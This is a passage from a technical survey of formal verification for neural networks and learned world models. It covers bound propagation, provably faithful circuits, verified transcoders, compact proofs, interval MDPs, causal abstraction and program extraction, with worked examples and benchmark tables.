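The time needed to answer one query also grows with the size of the network. ReLU, a very common activation function, passes on positive inputs and replaces negative ones with zero. A verifier that always reaches an answer must consider both cases for every neuron whose input can have either sign. With 50 such neurons, there are up to 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, combinations. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) notes that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so every known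 method takes exponential time in the worst case.

Bound propagation is faster but can fail to prove true statements. It computes limits on each layer's activations from limits on the previous layer's. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. One layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the next adds the two. The sum is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. But a method that tracks only the separate limits on y₁ and y₂, which are −2 and 2 for each, computes limits of −4 and 4 for the sum. Such errors can multiply from layer to layer. A better method, CROWN, writes the limits as linear functions of the original inputs, so x₂ cancels.

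The verifier α,β-CROWN combines tight bounds of this kind with case splitting. It took first place in the competition reported in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The scoring awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, which discourages unsound shortcuts. The competition allows a total of six hours for each set of related queries, which would give each of our 50,000 queries less than half a second.

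Proofs of this general kind already exist for small systems. *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025) trains an encoder that maps the states of a system to two numbers, divides the plane of these numbers into cells, and adds an edge wherever the dynamics might lead from one cell to another. A theorem shows that this finite model is sound. Verification then sorts the cells into those that certainly reach the goal safely, those that certainly don't, and those it can't decide. However, the systems in the case studies had only three and six dimensions. The encoder was also part of the method from the start, so nobody had to find the two numbers inside an already trained network.

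A verifier can also avoid the search for a state map by working directly with the physical state. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), the world model is a renderer that turns a physical state and a few physical conditions into a camera image. The verifier encloses the reachable physical states in boxes and checks that no box overlaps the unsafe region. This works because someone chose the state variables in advance, whereas a world model trained on raw video has to learn its own.

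### Circuits that provably agree with the network

For ordinary trained networks, the closest results to a proof of a match are about circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's neurons or other components that is supposed to account for the network's behaviour on some task. Researchers usually test a circuit by fixing all other components at zero or their average values, running the network on some examples, and checking that the output barely changes.

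Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the examples with a proof over a continuous set of inputs. They make a copy of the circuit, place it next to the full network and feed the same input to both. The verifier treats the pair as one larger network with two sets of outputs. It then has to prove that

|N(x) − C(x)| ≤ δ

for every input x in the set, where N(x) is the network's score for the correct answer, C(x) is the circuit's score, and δ is a chosen tolerance. The set consists of all images that differ from one of three given images by at most ε at each pixel.

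The search starts with the whole network, which trivially agrees with itself. It removes one component at a time, from the last layers towards the first, and keeps each removal only if the verifier proves that the smaller circuit still agrees. Hadad and colleagues used α,β-CROWN with a limit of 45 seconds per query and tested four small image networks. For comparison, they ran the same search but tested agreement on only the three images instead of proving it, then used the verifier to check whether the resulting circuits agreed on the whole set.

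| Network's task | Components | Average circuit, from examples | Average circuit, with proofs | Example-based circuits that agree on the whole set | Time per circuit, with proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
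| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

All the circuits with proofs agree on the whole set, as the method guarantees. The search from examples took less than half a second on average. The percentages exclude cases where the final check timed out, which were at most 5% for any network.

More than half of the ordinary circuits therefore failed under changes too small to see, although they had passed on the images themselves. The circuits with proofs needed only a few more components. But in the digit network, enlarging the set of inputs from ε = 0.005 to ε = 0.05 increased the average circuit from 14.5 of the 31 neurons to 28.8, so almost nothing could be removed. The hidden states in one cell of a state map differ by far more than a slight change to each number, so a proof over a whole cell may also need nearly the entire network.

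The agreement is also loose. The tolerance δ was 2 for digits and everyday objects and 5 for traffic signs, and it applied only to the score for the correct answer. Two networks can meet this condition and still choose different answers. In a separate experiment on digits, Hadad and colleagues required the correct answer to keep at least half of its original lead over the runner-up, and 73% of the example-based circuits passed.

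### Replacing everything outside the circuit

Hadad and colleagues prove a second kind of guarantee, which is closer to what a state map needs. Fixing the other components at zero is arbitrary, since the network may never produce those values together. So they run the circuit on a fixed input, x, and set the components outside it to the activations they have when the full network runs on a second input, z. The verifier must prove that the circuit's output stays within δ of the full network's normal output on x for every z in the allowed set.

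Circuits found by setting the other components to zero or to their averages met this condition in 33% to 63% of cases, depending on the network and method. The proved circuits took between 3 and 90 minutes each. For everyday objects, the proved circuits kept an average of 65.6 of the 72 filters, with a much stricter tolerance of 0.1. This comparison excludes the 31% of cases in which the check timed out.

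This resembles the reversed swap that tests for closure, where we kept a variable and replaced the rest of the hidden state, but the proof covers a continuous range of replacements. Suppose the circuit is a group of numbers in the hidden state, and the output is the next high-level state. If we keep the group's values fixed and replacing all the other numbers never changes the output, the group determines the next high-level state by itself, at least for those values.

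Proving that a circuit is as small as possible is harder than proving that it works. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four degrees of minimality. The weakest requires that at least one component be indispensable. The second requires that no single component can be removed, and the third that no group of components can be removed. The strongest requires that no faithful circuit in the network have fewer components. Their example is a network that computes x₂ by combining six parts with exclusive or. The first part is x₂, the second is x₁, and the fourth is the exclusive or of x₁ and x₂. The second and fourth together give x₂, and neither can be dropped, but the first part alone is a smaller circuit.

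If adding components never breaks a working circuit, removing components one by one leads to a circuit from which no group of components can be removed without breaking it. Hadad and colleagues prove that adding components never breaks a working circuit when the verifier checks both kinds of guarantee together, over suitable sets, and when any mixture of activations from two inputs could also arise from a single input. The last condition is strong because natural activations allow all such mixtures only if they fill a box, as Grant and colleagues showed for interventions.

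### From a verified circuit to a verified abstraction

A verified circuit is a smaller version of the same network. It has no named variables that each take a few possible values, no state map and no transition rule, so a model checker has nothing to search. The proof also covers only one pass, on inputs close to a few given images, and compares only final outputs.

The paired encoding can still prove a causal abstraction if we change what goes into it. Instead of a copy of the circuit, we put the high-level rule G next to F, written as a small network. Both branches start from the same hidden state h. One computes the coordinates of F(h, a) along the DAS directions, and the other reads the coordinates of h and applies G. Let p(h) be the coordinates Qᵣᵀh before any division into cells. The verifier then tries to prove

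‖p(F(h, a)) − G(p(h), a)‖ ≤ α

for every h in B. If it succeeds, α is a true worst-case error, so the checker can add edges to every cell within α of the prediction and remain sound. It is also the kind of error that the bounds for contracting dynamics require.

Until recently, tools had no standard way to express such a query. Ladner and colleagues describe a new format, VNN-LIB 2.0, that, unlike its predecessor, can relate several networks, or several uses of one network, in a single specification.

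A proof over all of B would also cover every interchange intervention on the hidden state that stays in B, because swapping a variable's coordinates produces another hidden state. If B is a box with sides along the DAS directions and the remaining directions, swapping coordinates between two hidden states in B always produces a hidden state in B. The analyst would then no longer need IIA to justify the edges, though IIA would still have been useful for finding the variables.

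### Stand-ins for the layers of a language model

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) applies the same idea of a paired network to language models. Interpretability researchers often study a stand-in for part of a language model, such as a sparse autoencoder for a layer's activations or a transcoder for a feed-forward block. A transcoder's features are easier to read than the block's own neurons, but they describe the language model only as far as the transcoder matches the block.

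For each layer, Ladner and Althoff subtract the stand-in's output from the real one and use a verifier to prove a limit on the largest difference in any coordinate. The limit covers a continuous set of activations around a sentence and versions of it with synonyms. They try successive values to find the smallest limit the verifier can prove, and search for activations that produce large differences to see how far below that limit the true maximum could be. On GPT-2, the difference between the two outputs was large and grew in later layers. The largest differences found by the search also grew, so the growth wasn't just due to a weakness of the verifier.

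They then trained the stand-in to be easier to verify by penalising the whole set of possible differences instead of the differences on examples. For one layer of GPT-2, this reduced the proved limit by about 90%. This suggests that a designer could also make the leftover directions of a state map less harmful by training the world model to keep their influence small.

The proofs cover separate layers. To join them, Ladner and Althoff propose proving that every output of one block lies inside the set that the next block's proof covers. The logic is the same as for proving that F maps B into B. They haven't achieved this yet because their sets are still too small, for example by a factor of five at one layer of GPT-2. For now, they build each layer's set from sampled sentences, so the set may not contain all the activations that the synonyms can produce.

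### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

General verifiers do not use knowledge of how a particular network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether an explanation of the network could make the proof shorter. They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the transformers were right for 99.92% of all possible inputs.

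Gross and colleagues found that the transformers attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. The order of the numbers hardly matters. This outlines the whole explanation, but a proof must also account for everything this outline omits.

A proof here is a calculation on the transformer's weights, together with an argument that the result can never exceed the true accuracy. Gross and colleagues measure its length by the number of arithmetic operations. The simplest proof runs the transformer on all 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, sequences. A shorter one uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. For a given largest number and last number, the worst case therefore fills the remaining positions with copies of a single number, so checking sequences with at most three different numbers is enough.

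| Proof | Operations, approximately | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of how attention depends on size | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, but without keeping averages together | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Use cheaper bounds for two of the matrices as well | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its bound is less than five percentage points weaker. Shortening the proof by a further factor of 16 makes the bound much worse.

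The fourth row omits a trick that also helps with proofs about F. Suppose two parts of a network contribute y and −y to the output, where y can be anything from 0 to 10. Their sum is always 0. If we find the worst case for each part separately, we get 0 and −10, and can conclude only that the sum is at least −10. Gross and colleagues tighten such bounds by moving the average effect of y from the second part to the first before looking for the worst cases, so that only the remainder needs a worst-case estimate.

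A proved accuracy of 95% is an average over inputs, so it doesn't justify omitting an edge. But the calculation behind it covers every input, and either shows that the output is right or counts it as wrong. A checker could rely on the outputs shown to be right and add edges for the rest. A 95% score from a sample is less useful because it gives no information about any particular untested input.

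### Errors without structure

Gross and colleagues consider unexplained noise the most serious obstacle. The matrix that determines attention in their transformers is the product of several weight matrices. A single simple pattern makes up nearly all of this product, with a strength of about 7,800, compared with 13 for the next strongest pattern. Replacing the product with this single pattern therefore causes only a small error.

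Simplifying the weight matrices before multiplying them would save work, but each simplification causes a small error. A proof must allow for the worst way these errors could combine, and the resulting bound is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which is too large for the proof to establish any useful accuracy. The errors don't combine this way in the trained transformers, but Gross and colleagues can prove this only by multiplying out the matrices. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why noise fails to build up.

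The 188 ignored coordinates in the example at the start pose the same problem. The verifier had to allow for an error of 1.88 because the high-level model included no reason for the coordinates to cancel. More computation can sometimes replace the missing explanation, but the high-level model was meant to avoid that computation.

Later work has made some compact proofs much stronger. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) trained 100 networks with one hidden layer to combine the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects. A proof based on a new explanation gave a bound near 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for the others, while a proof based on an older explanation gave no useful bound for any of them. Many of the failures occurred because the networks departed from the new explanation in identifiable ways. A network with a bound of 0%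 may still perform well, but this explanation can't prove it. So a verifier might need different explanations for two copies of one world model that differ only in their random starting weights.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) bounds what a feed-forward block does on every input, in time proportional to the number of parameters. It treats the neurons as points at which the network samples a curve, so that the sum of their outputs approximates the area under the curve. A standard calculation then bounds how far this sum can be from the true area, without checking each input separately. However, the test for a useful bound was lenient, since any relative error below 100% counted.

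People had to write all these proofs by hand for one task at a time. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to derive them from crosscoders, sparse autoencoders that describe several layers with one shared set of features. If eₗ is the largest error after layer l, the proof uses

eₗ ≤ Kₗ eₗ₋₁ + tₗ

where Kₗ is the most that layer l can stretch a difference, and tₗ is the error of the crosscoder's own prediction for that layer. This is the recursion for errors over time, with layers in place of steps. Much of tₗ comes from features that affect the same neuron. In ordinary crosscoders, the strongest feature accounts for 30% of the total feature contribution at a neuron on average, and a training penalty raised this to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction. Even so, the bound is informative only within a single feed-forward layer. For the whole model, a language model with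 33 million parameters, it is vacuous.

### Universal claims about bounded regions

These results bear on what interpretability should deliver. One view is that it should aim for claims about every input in a stated, limited region. Engineers can prove that a particular routine never writes outside its own memory, even though nobody can prove that a whole web browser will never crash. In the same way, we might prove that one part of a network can't activate a certain feature on any input in the region, or that an edit removes a fault without changing any other behaviour there. A single counterexample refutes such a claim, but not a claim about an average score. The explanation behind the claim doesn't have to be unique, which suits a checker that can work with any sound state map.

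The case against this view is that the regions may be too small to matter. When Hadad and colleagues let each pixel change by up to 0.05, the proved circuit for digits grew to almost the whole network. A claim about a region also helps a safety proof only if the world model's state stays in that region. We can choose the region for one classification of one image, but in a run of 1,000 steps the network's own dynamics determine each new state, and the region has to contain them all. Even with a restricted claim, the hard part is still to find a region that F maps into itself and that is small enough for tight bounds.

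Training can help with this more than a better verifier alone. Developers can train a world model with a penalty on transitions that leave B, just as Ladner and Althoff penalised the set of differences between a layer and its stand-in. The task then becomes building a network with a provable explanation rather than explaining an existing one, though the resulting network may be less accurate.

### How large a network can verifiers handle?

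The largest network that verifiers can handle depends on the size of the region and the number of layers. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) gives a rough limit of 10 million parameters. Beyond that, verifiers run out of time or return bounds too loose to use.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin ran CROWN on a larger network, with a single hidden layer of 262,144 neurons and about 1.07 billion weights. This took 27 gigabytes of memory on one graphics processor, or half that on each of two. The experiment measured memory use, however, and a bound that fits in memory may still be loose. To split the network between processors this way, they had to use the cruder interval method in some places. The resulting bounds matched the ordinary ones except for rounding in a network with two layers of 256 neurons, but were off by as much as 792 with six layers. A second technique saved less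 memory but kept the bounds identical, and they used it to complete a proof for a standard image classifier with many layers.

Ladner and Althoff could also verify stand-ins for layers of Llama 3.2 1B, whose feed-forward blocks have 8,192 hidden neurons each. A typical check of one language model layer for one sentence took 1.4 minutes on a laptop. As before, each check covered only a single layer and a small region.

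Nearly all of these proofs assume exact arithmetic, but real networks round every result. Ladner and colleagues warn that a counterexample very close to a boundary can appear or disappear depending on how a computer runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) analyses the program that the computer executes, and finds that networks of 64 to 512 neurons are at the upper limit of what current tools can handle. A world model's verifier could instead leave a margin around every cell, but choosing the margin's width would require a proved limit on the rounding error.

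World models span this whole range. The largest network in the circuit experiments, the one for traffic signs, has about 273,000 parameters. World2vec, the small world model trained to have a consistent state, has 263,000, so a verifier could plausibly handle it, though its regions would be much larger. DreamerV3 has 12 million to 400 million parameters, so its smallest version is about at the survey's limit. The verifier can leave out the parameters that encode and decode images when it checks one step of F, but it still needs the encoder to prove that every run starts inside B. Diffusion models such as DIAMOND are harder to verify than their parameter counts suggest, because they run their network several times to produce one frame and the verifier has to analyse all those passes as a single step.

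A fixed state map considerably reduces the work of proving that long runs are safe, because each query contains F only once and the model checker extends the result to runs of any length. Without the map, proving that a run of 1,000 steps is safe means analysing 1,000 copies of F in a row, with bounds that usually loosen at every copy.

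## What can be done with variables that are only approximately right?

So far, verifiers can prove that a high-level model matches a network only for small networks and small regions. The variables DAS finds in larger networks are usually only roughly right, but they can still be useful. A verifier can treat them as guesses to check and refine, or keep them and bound their error. A developer can instead train the network to fit them better, or extract a program from the network and verify the program.

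### Guessing the cells and refining them

A predicate is a statement that is true or false of each state, such as "the distance is at most 3". Interpretability provides candidate predicates, and k predicates divide the states into at most 2ᵏ cells. A sound method then finds the edges between cells, for instance by using a neural network verifier to check which cells each cell can lead to. If the predicates are badly chosen, the proof may fail, but the method still can't prove anything false.

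Suppose DAS has found both the distance d and the speed s of the toy vehicle, but the analyst starts with the cells Far, Near and Hit, which use only d. As before, the state (1, 2) causes a false alarm, so the analyst tries splitting Near by speed into a slow part, with s ≤ 1, and a fast part.

The checker now reports a path from Far through the fast part of Near to Hit. From Far, a vehicle can enter this part only at (2, 2) or (3, 2), and the collision again starts from (1, 2). Adding the predicate d ≥ 2 separates these states, and the third check succeeds:

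| Cell | Cells it can reach in one step |
|---|---|
| Far | Far; Near and slow; Near and fast with d ≥ 2 |
| Near and slow | Near and slow |
| Near and fast with d ≥ 2 | Near and slow |
| Near and fast with d = 1 | Hit |
| Hit | Hit |

An analyst who had guessed the stopping margin would have needed one new predicate instead of two. If the speed limit were 3, the first counterexample would be real and no choice of predicates could remove it, because a vehicle can go from (4, 3) to (1, 3) and then collide.

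In a network, the state behind a false alarm is a hidden state, and the analyst can read all the known variables from it. If none of them separates it from the harmless states in its cell, a variable is missing. The analyst could then collect hidden states from that cell that lead to different next cells, and search for a direction that separates them. This narrows the search for variables to a distinction the proof needs.

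However, the process may never finish. A network with continuous hidden states can keep producing false alarms, and each new predicate can double the number of cells.

When a counterexample is real, engineers will want to know which decision caused it. Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour use refinement for this too. Their algorithm adds states to its under-approximation, or removes spurious states from its over-approximation, until it can confirm a cause. It is sound but may miss causes. In three case studies, including a simulated F-16 autopilot, it was several orders of magnitude faster than searching the full model.

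A guess can also be a complete transition model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes that a language model write a small world model as a program for a probabilistic model checker. The checker returns counterexamples, the language model revises the program, and the agent tries the resulting policy and collects new observations. For example, if a delivery robot finds a corridor blocked, the language model rewrites the program and the checker tests it again.

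This is a research agenda without experiments. Its checker compares the program with the specification, not with the environment, so a program that wrongly leaves out a collision would pass. Proving something about a neural world model F this way would also require a verifier in the loop that compares the program with F.

### Replacing each probability with a range

In a world model with random transitions, states in the same cell may have different probabilities of moving to a given next cell. An interval MDP records the lowest and highest of these probabilities for each cell, action and next cell, and the checker has to allow for any value in between.

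Suppose the states in a cell reach a bad cell at the next step with a probability between 0.01 and 0.05, and otherwise stay where they are. If p is the probability at each step, the probability of reaching the bad cell within three steps is 1 − (1 − p)³:

| Value used for p | Within three steps |
|---|---|
| Lower end of the interval, 0.01 | 3.0% |
| Average if half the states have 0.01 and half 0.05, 0.03 | 8.7% |
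| Average if 39 states have 0.01 and one has 0.05, 0.011 | 3.3% |
| Upper end of the interval, 0.05 | 14.3% |

If the requirement is a risk of at most 10%, both averaged models pass. But a run that stays in a state where the probability is 0.05 has a 14.3% risk, however many safer states share its cell. The interval model correctly leaves this cell uncertified.

The interval model can also fail to verify a world model that is safe. Suppose a run leaves the riskiest state after one step and then spends two steps in states with a risk of 0.01 per step. Its true risk is 1 − 0.95 × 0.99², or 6.9%, which meets the requirement. The interval model still gives 14.3%, because it doesn't record that the run has moved to a safer part of the cell.

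Intervals help less if F is deterministic. Each hidden state then reaches a given target cell with probability 0 or 1, so if only some states in the starting cell reach the target, the interval runs from 0 to 1. The worst case is the same as in existential abstraction. For any network, a verifier also has to prove the interval's bounds.

*Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues, 2026) compares intervals with averages and with stochastic games. It proves that the averaged model guarantees neither a lower nor an upper bound on the true value. In one example, the highest achievable probability of reaching a goal is 0.6, but the averaged model gives 0.5 after merging two states and 1 after merging three. The interval MDP and the stochastic game each give a range that contains the true value, however the states are grouped.

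In the stochastic game, an opponent chooses which original state in the cell the system is in, and the controller then chooses an action. Suppose a cell contains two states, one with an obstacle on the left and the other with an obstacle on the right. In the interval MDP, the controller must steer without knowing which state it is in. For either direction, the collision probability can be anything from 0 to 1, so the worst case is a certain collision. In the game, the controller sees the opponent's choice and always steers away from the obstacle. The game's answer is right only for a controller that can distinguish the two states, which it can't do from the high-level state alone.

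### Choosing cells by what causes success or failure

The bounds hold for any cells, but poorly chosen cells make them too wide to use. Schmidt and colleagues choose cells by asking which values of the state variables cause a property to hold or fail. Their running example is an electric taxi that has to deliver a passenger before its battery runs out. The taxi's state consists of its two grid coordinates, the battery charge, and whether the passenger is on board. There are 93 states on a 3 × 3 grid and about 10 million on a 100 × 100 grid.

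The method works as follows:

1. A model checker solves the whole MDP and gives each state a value, such as the lowest achievable probability of running out of battery.
2. The states whose values are above or below a chosen threshold form the effect set.
3. Each predicate compares one variable with one value, such as "battery ≥ 3". A cause is a minimal set of predicates that guarantees the effect: every possible state that satisfies all of them is in the effect set, and dropping any predicate would let in a state that isn't.
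4. The program collects enough causes to cover the effect set, and puts states that satisfy exactly the same causes in one cell.

In the taxi example, one cause is "battery ≥ 1, x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 2", which describes a taxi that is at the charging station and has some charge.

We can apply this to the toy vehicle, with "never collides" as the effect. The effect holds in 26 of the 30 states, and two causes, "d ≥ 2" and "d ≥ 1 and s ≤ 1", cover them all. Sorting states by these causes gives four cells. No cell may mix bad states with others, so we split the one that contains both the collisions and the state (1, 2). This gives five cells, and no step leads from a safe cell to an unsafe one, so the proof succeeds. The causes use the same thresholds, d ≥ 2 and s ≤ 1, that the refinement loop found by following false alarms, but this method required us to know in advance which of the 30 states were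 safe.

Schmidt and colleagues also test a finer version that uses each effect set as the target for the next round and repeats this six times, so the cells reflect how close a state is to the original target. A simpler version only removes variables that appear in no cause, such as the passenger when the question is about the battery. In 38% of their benchmarks, it couldn't remove any.

### Smaller models and the policies they give

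The benchmarks include grid worlds, network protocols and a resource scheduler, each in three sizes. These are the numbers of states in four of them:

| Benchmark | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network protocol with collisions | 1,038 | 36,850 | 761,962 |
| Grid world with a pursuer to evade | 4,463 | 63,899 | 398,271 |
| Resource scheduler | 4,356 | 24,282 | 223,542 |
| Sensor network | 7,222 | 66,051 | 462,056 |

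(One grid world appears with 5,111,920 states at its largest size. The smaller versions have N³ − N states, which would give 511,920 for N = 80, so this is probably a misprint.)

The basic method kept fewer than 20% of the states on 13 of 14 benchmarks. The iterative version usually kept more, but it gave a narrow range for the true value on 10 of the 14 and a much wider one on many of the others. Across all the experiments, the interval MDPs gave a range from 0 to 1, which provides no information, in about half the cases. The games often gave tighter ranges, and sometimes the exact value.

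To measure policy quality, Schmidt and colleagues computed the best policy in the small model, ran it in the original MDP, and scored it from 0 (as good as the best possible policy) to 1 (as bad as the worst). The iterative version did well on only 5 of the 14 benchmarks. The averaged models, which have no guarantee, gave nearly perfect policies in almost half the experiments and reasonable ones in about 35 of 44, so averaging may be good enough for finding a policy if another method checks whether that policy is safe.

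Zennaro, Bishop and colleagues (2024), in *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits*, show that even an exact abstraction can lead to the wrong choice of action if the low-level and high-level models assign different rewards to the same outcomes. Suppose one action always gives a slow trip, and another gives a fast trip or a crash with equal probability. If the low-level rewards for a crash, a slow trip and a fast trip are 0, 0.5 and 0.6, the first action is better. If the high-level rewards are 0, 0.3 and 1, the second looks better, although both models predict the outcomes perfectly. Zennaro and colleagues prove that an action's expected reward differs between the models by at most the worst-case error in the predicted outcomes plus the worst-case difference in rewards.

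### What transfers from small models to large ones

Because the method has to solve the whole MDP first, it can't yet help with models too large to solve. Finding the causes also takes a lot of computation. On a workstation with 24 processor cores, some calculations for the larger models were still running after 12 hours.

Schmidt and colleagues therefore found causes in small versions of their benchmarks and used them to group the states of larger versions. This reduced the larger models to less than 20% of their size, even where the small model had kept more than 60% of its own. On several of the largest models, the resulting policies were close to optimal. On others they were much worse, and sometimes as bad as the worst possible policy. For medium-sized models, causes found in models of that size usually worked better than causes from the small ones, but took longer to compute.

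The approach worked best when whole variables, or large parts of their ranges, were irrelevant to the property. It did poorly on artificial models whose variables had little meaning and whose result depended on a single state, where it could produce just two cells.

Each benchmark that Schmidt and colleagues used is a program in a modelling language that lists every variable and defines how it changes, so they did not have to find variables in a network. To use the method on a neural world model, one would first have to find the variables with something like DAS. One would also have to prove that the probabilities in the interval MDP hold for all the hidden states in each cell.

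The transfer results still suggest that an analyst could find causes in a toy version of an environment, such as a small grid, and use the same predicates as cells for a large world model. The ranges are valid for any cells, so causes that transfer badly would make the ranges wider but not invalid.

### Intervals for what would have happened

Schmidt and colleagues also cite earlier work that combines causal models with interval MDPs, but its intervals have a different purpose. In *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025), Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti ask what would have happened in an observed run if the agent had acted differently. A doctor, for example, might ask whether another treatment would have helped a particular patient. The transition probabilities alone don't determine the answer, because many causal models fit them.

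In one example from Lally and colleagues, a system in state 0 moved to state 1. From state 1, it normally moves to state 0 with probability 0.4 and to state 2 with probability 0.6. They ask how likely it would have been to move to state 0 if it had been in state 1 at that moment. Without further assumptions, any answer from 0 to 1 fits. One popular causal model gives 0.35. Lally and colleagues add two assumptions, which make the answer exactly 0.4. One of them is that an outcome that was possible but didn't occur can't become more likely in the imagined case.

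They derive formulas for these bounds, which makes their method 4 to 251 times faster than that popular model. They also warn that loose bounds can compound over several steps until they are of little use. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) extends the approach to uncertain transition probabilities.

This work doesn't merge states, so it doesn't make a model easier to check. The ambiguity it handles also largely disappears for a neural world model, because we can record the network's random draw, change the action and rerun the step. The ambiguity remains a problem if we want to know what would have happened in the real environment.

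### Training the network to match the high-level model

All these methods leave the network as it is. Interchange intervention training changes its weights instead. Geiger and colleagues, who used it to repair the small network for "p and q", run interchange interventions during training and treat the high-level model's output after each swap as the correct answer. In the notation used earlier for IIA, the training loss for a variable V is

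Σ Loss( H(b, V from s), L(b, Π(V) from s) )

If the loss is zero over all pairs, the IIA for V is 1 and the abstraction is exact. The reverse isn't true, since the repaired network for "p and q" passed every interchange test even though its loss was above zero.

One of Geiger and colleagues' larger tests used grids of four handwritten digits, where the top left digit determines which of the other three to report. The high-level model recognises the four digits and then looks up the right one. On this task and two language tasks, networks trained with swaps generalised better and matched the high-level model more closely than networks trained with two more conventional methods. But they also write that perfect IIA is rare in complex networks.

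To train a world model this way, a developer could use the next high-level state as the output to match. The training would then favour closure as well as correct predictions. The main risk is choosing the wrong high-level model. If that model left out the vehicle's speed, training would push the network to ignore speed too, and its predictions would get worse.

*Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026) proves a related result for a world model that predicts whole segments of a run. The parts that predict a segment's reward and the next abstract state receive only the current abstract state and a latent code for the segment, so these predictions can depend on earlier history only through those two inputs. If training reaches the global optimum and the model is flexible enough to represent the true probabilities exactly, the same holds in the data. Grouping histories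 by abstract state then gives a bisimulation over segments.

A developer cannot confirm from a sample that the loss is zero over all pairs or that training has reached a global optimum. They would still need to verify the trained network, although training might make the proof much easier.

### Learning a small model with a bound on its error

*Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) gives a guarantee that applies when the match is imperfect. Given a trained policy and an environment that can be simulated, the method learns an encoder that turns each state into a short string of bits, a small MDP whose states are these strings, and a simplified policy that sees only the bits. It reserves a few bits for labels such as "unsafe", so states that share a string are either all safe or all unsafe.

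Let L_R be the average error in the predicted reward, and L_P the average distance between the real and predicted distributions of the next string, both measured on the states the simplified policy visits. Let γ be the discount factor, which makes each later step count slightly less. The average bisimulation distance between a state and its string is then at most

(L_R + γL_P) / (1 − γ)

A distance of 0 means the two behave identically, and the distance can't exceed 1. With γ = 0.99, dividing by 1 − γ multiplies the error by 100, much as the bounds for long runs multiplied it by the number of steps H.

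Delgrange and colleagues tested the method on five standard control tasks. The last two columns give the bound that follows from their measured losses and the probability of failure they computed in the small model.

| Task | States in the small model | L_R | L_P | Bound on the distance | Discounted probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.005 | 0.40 | 40 | 3.2% |
| Mountain Car | 1,024 | 0.014 | 0.38 | 39 | 0% |
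| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.035 | 0.65 | 68 | 0.2% |
| Lunar Lander | 16,384 | 0.021 | 0.13 | 15 | 7.0% |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.027 | 0.54 | 56 | 3.5% |

All five bounds are far above 1, so they guarantee nothing. To guarantee a distance of at most 0.01, L_P would have to be about 0.0001, or about 1,300 times smaller than the best value in the table. The measured losses are upper limits estimated from samples, so the true losses may be lower. The small models were still useful, since the simplified policies performed about as well as the originals. But the 3.2% for CartPole applies to the small model, and the bound doesn't show that the figure for the real task is close to it.

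Discounting also makes late failures count less. With γ = 0.99, a failure that is certain to happen at step 200 contributes only 13%. Even a small bound would be an average over the states that one policy visits, so for two particular states with the same string, the guarantee weakens as the policy visits them less often. If it visits each of them in one step out of 1,000, the bound is 2,000 times larger.

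In the 2026 agenda, Delgrange calls current estimates of abstraction error conservative and often static, because they assume fixed data or a fully explored set of states. For example, a warehouse robot trained mainly in one corridor might discover a shortcut that its world model predicts is safe, although the robot has never encountered the forklifts there. Delgrange proposes estimating the error locally as the robot learns, so that a verifier can mark the shortcut as uncertified.

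### Extracting a program and verifying it

If a network's variables take only a few values, one can try to replace the whole network with a program. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated this for small recurrent networks. Their system, MIPS, searches for the smallest network that solves a task perfectly on test data, simplifies its weights and collects its hidden states. If the hidden states form tight clusters, MIPS tries to label each cluster with bits or whole numbers. For example, hidden values of 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 equal 1.5k + 0.2 for k = 1, 2, 4 and 5, so the network may be storing the whole number k.

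MIPS then records how each label and input lead to the next label, searches for a short formula that gives the same results, and writes it as Python code. For a network that adds two binary numbers, 10,000 hidden states formed four clusters, one for each combination of an output bit and a carry bit. The program adds the numbers with the carrying method taught in school, applied to binary. It outputs the exclusive or of the next two input bits and the carry, and sets the new carry to 1 if at least two of those three bits are 1.

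MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, could not solve by writing code from examples. Three of the 32 involved predicting an object's motion under simple physical forces, but MIPS failed on a similar task with a magnetic field.

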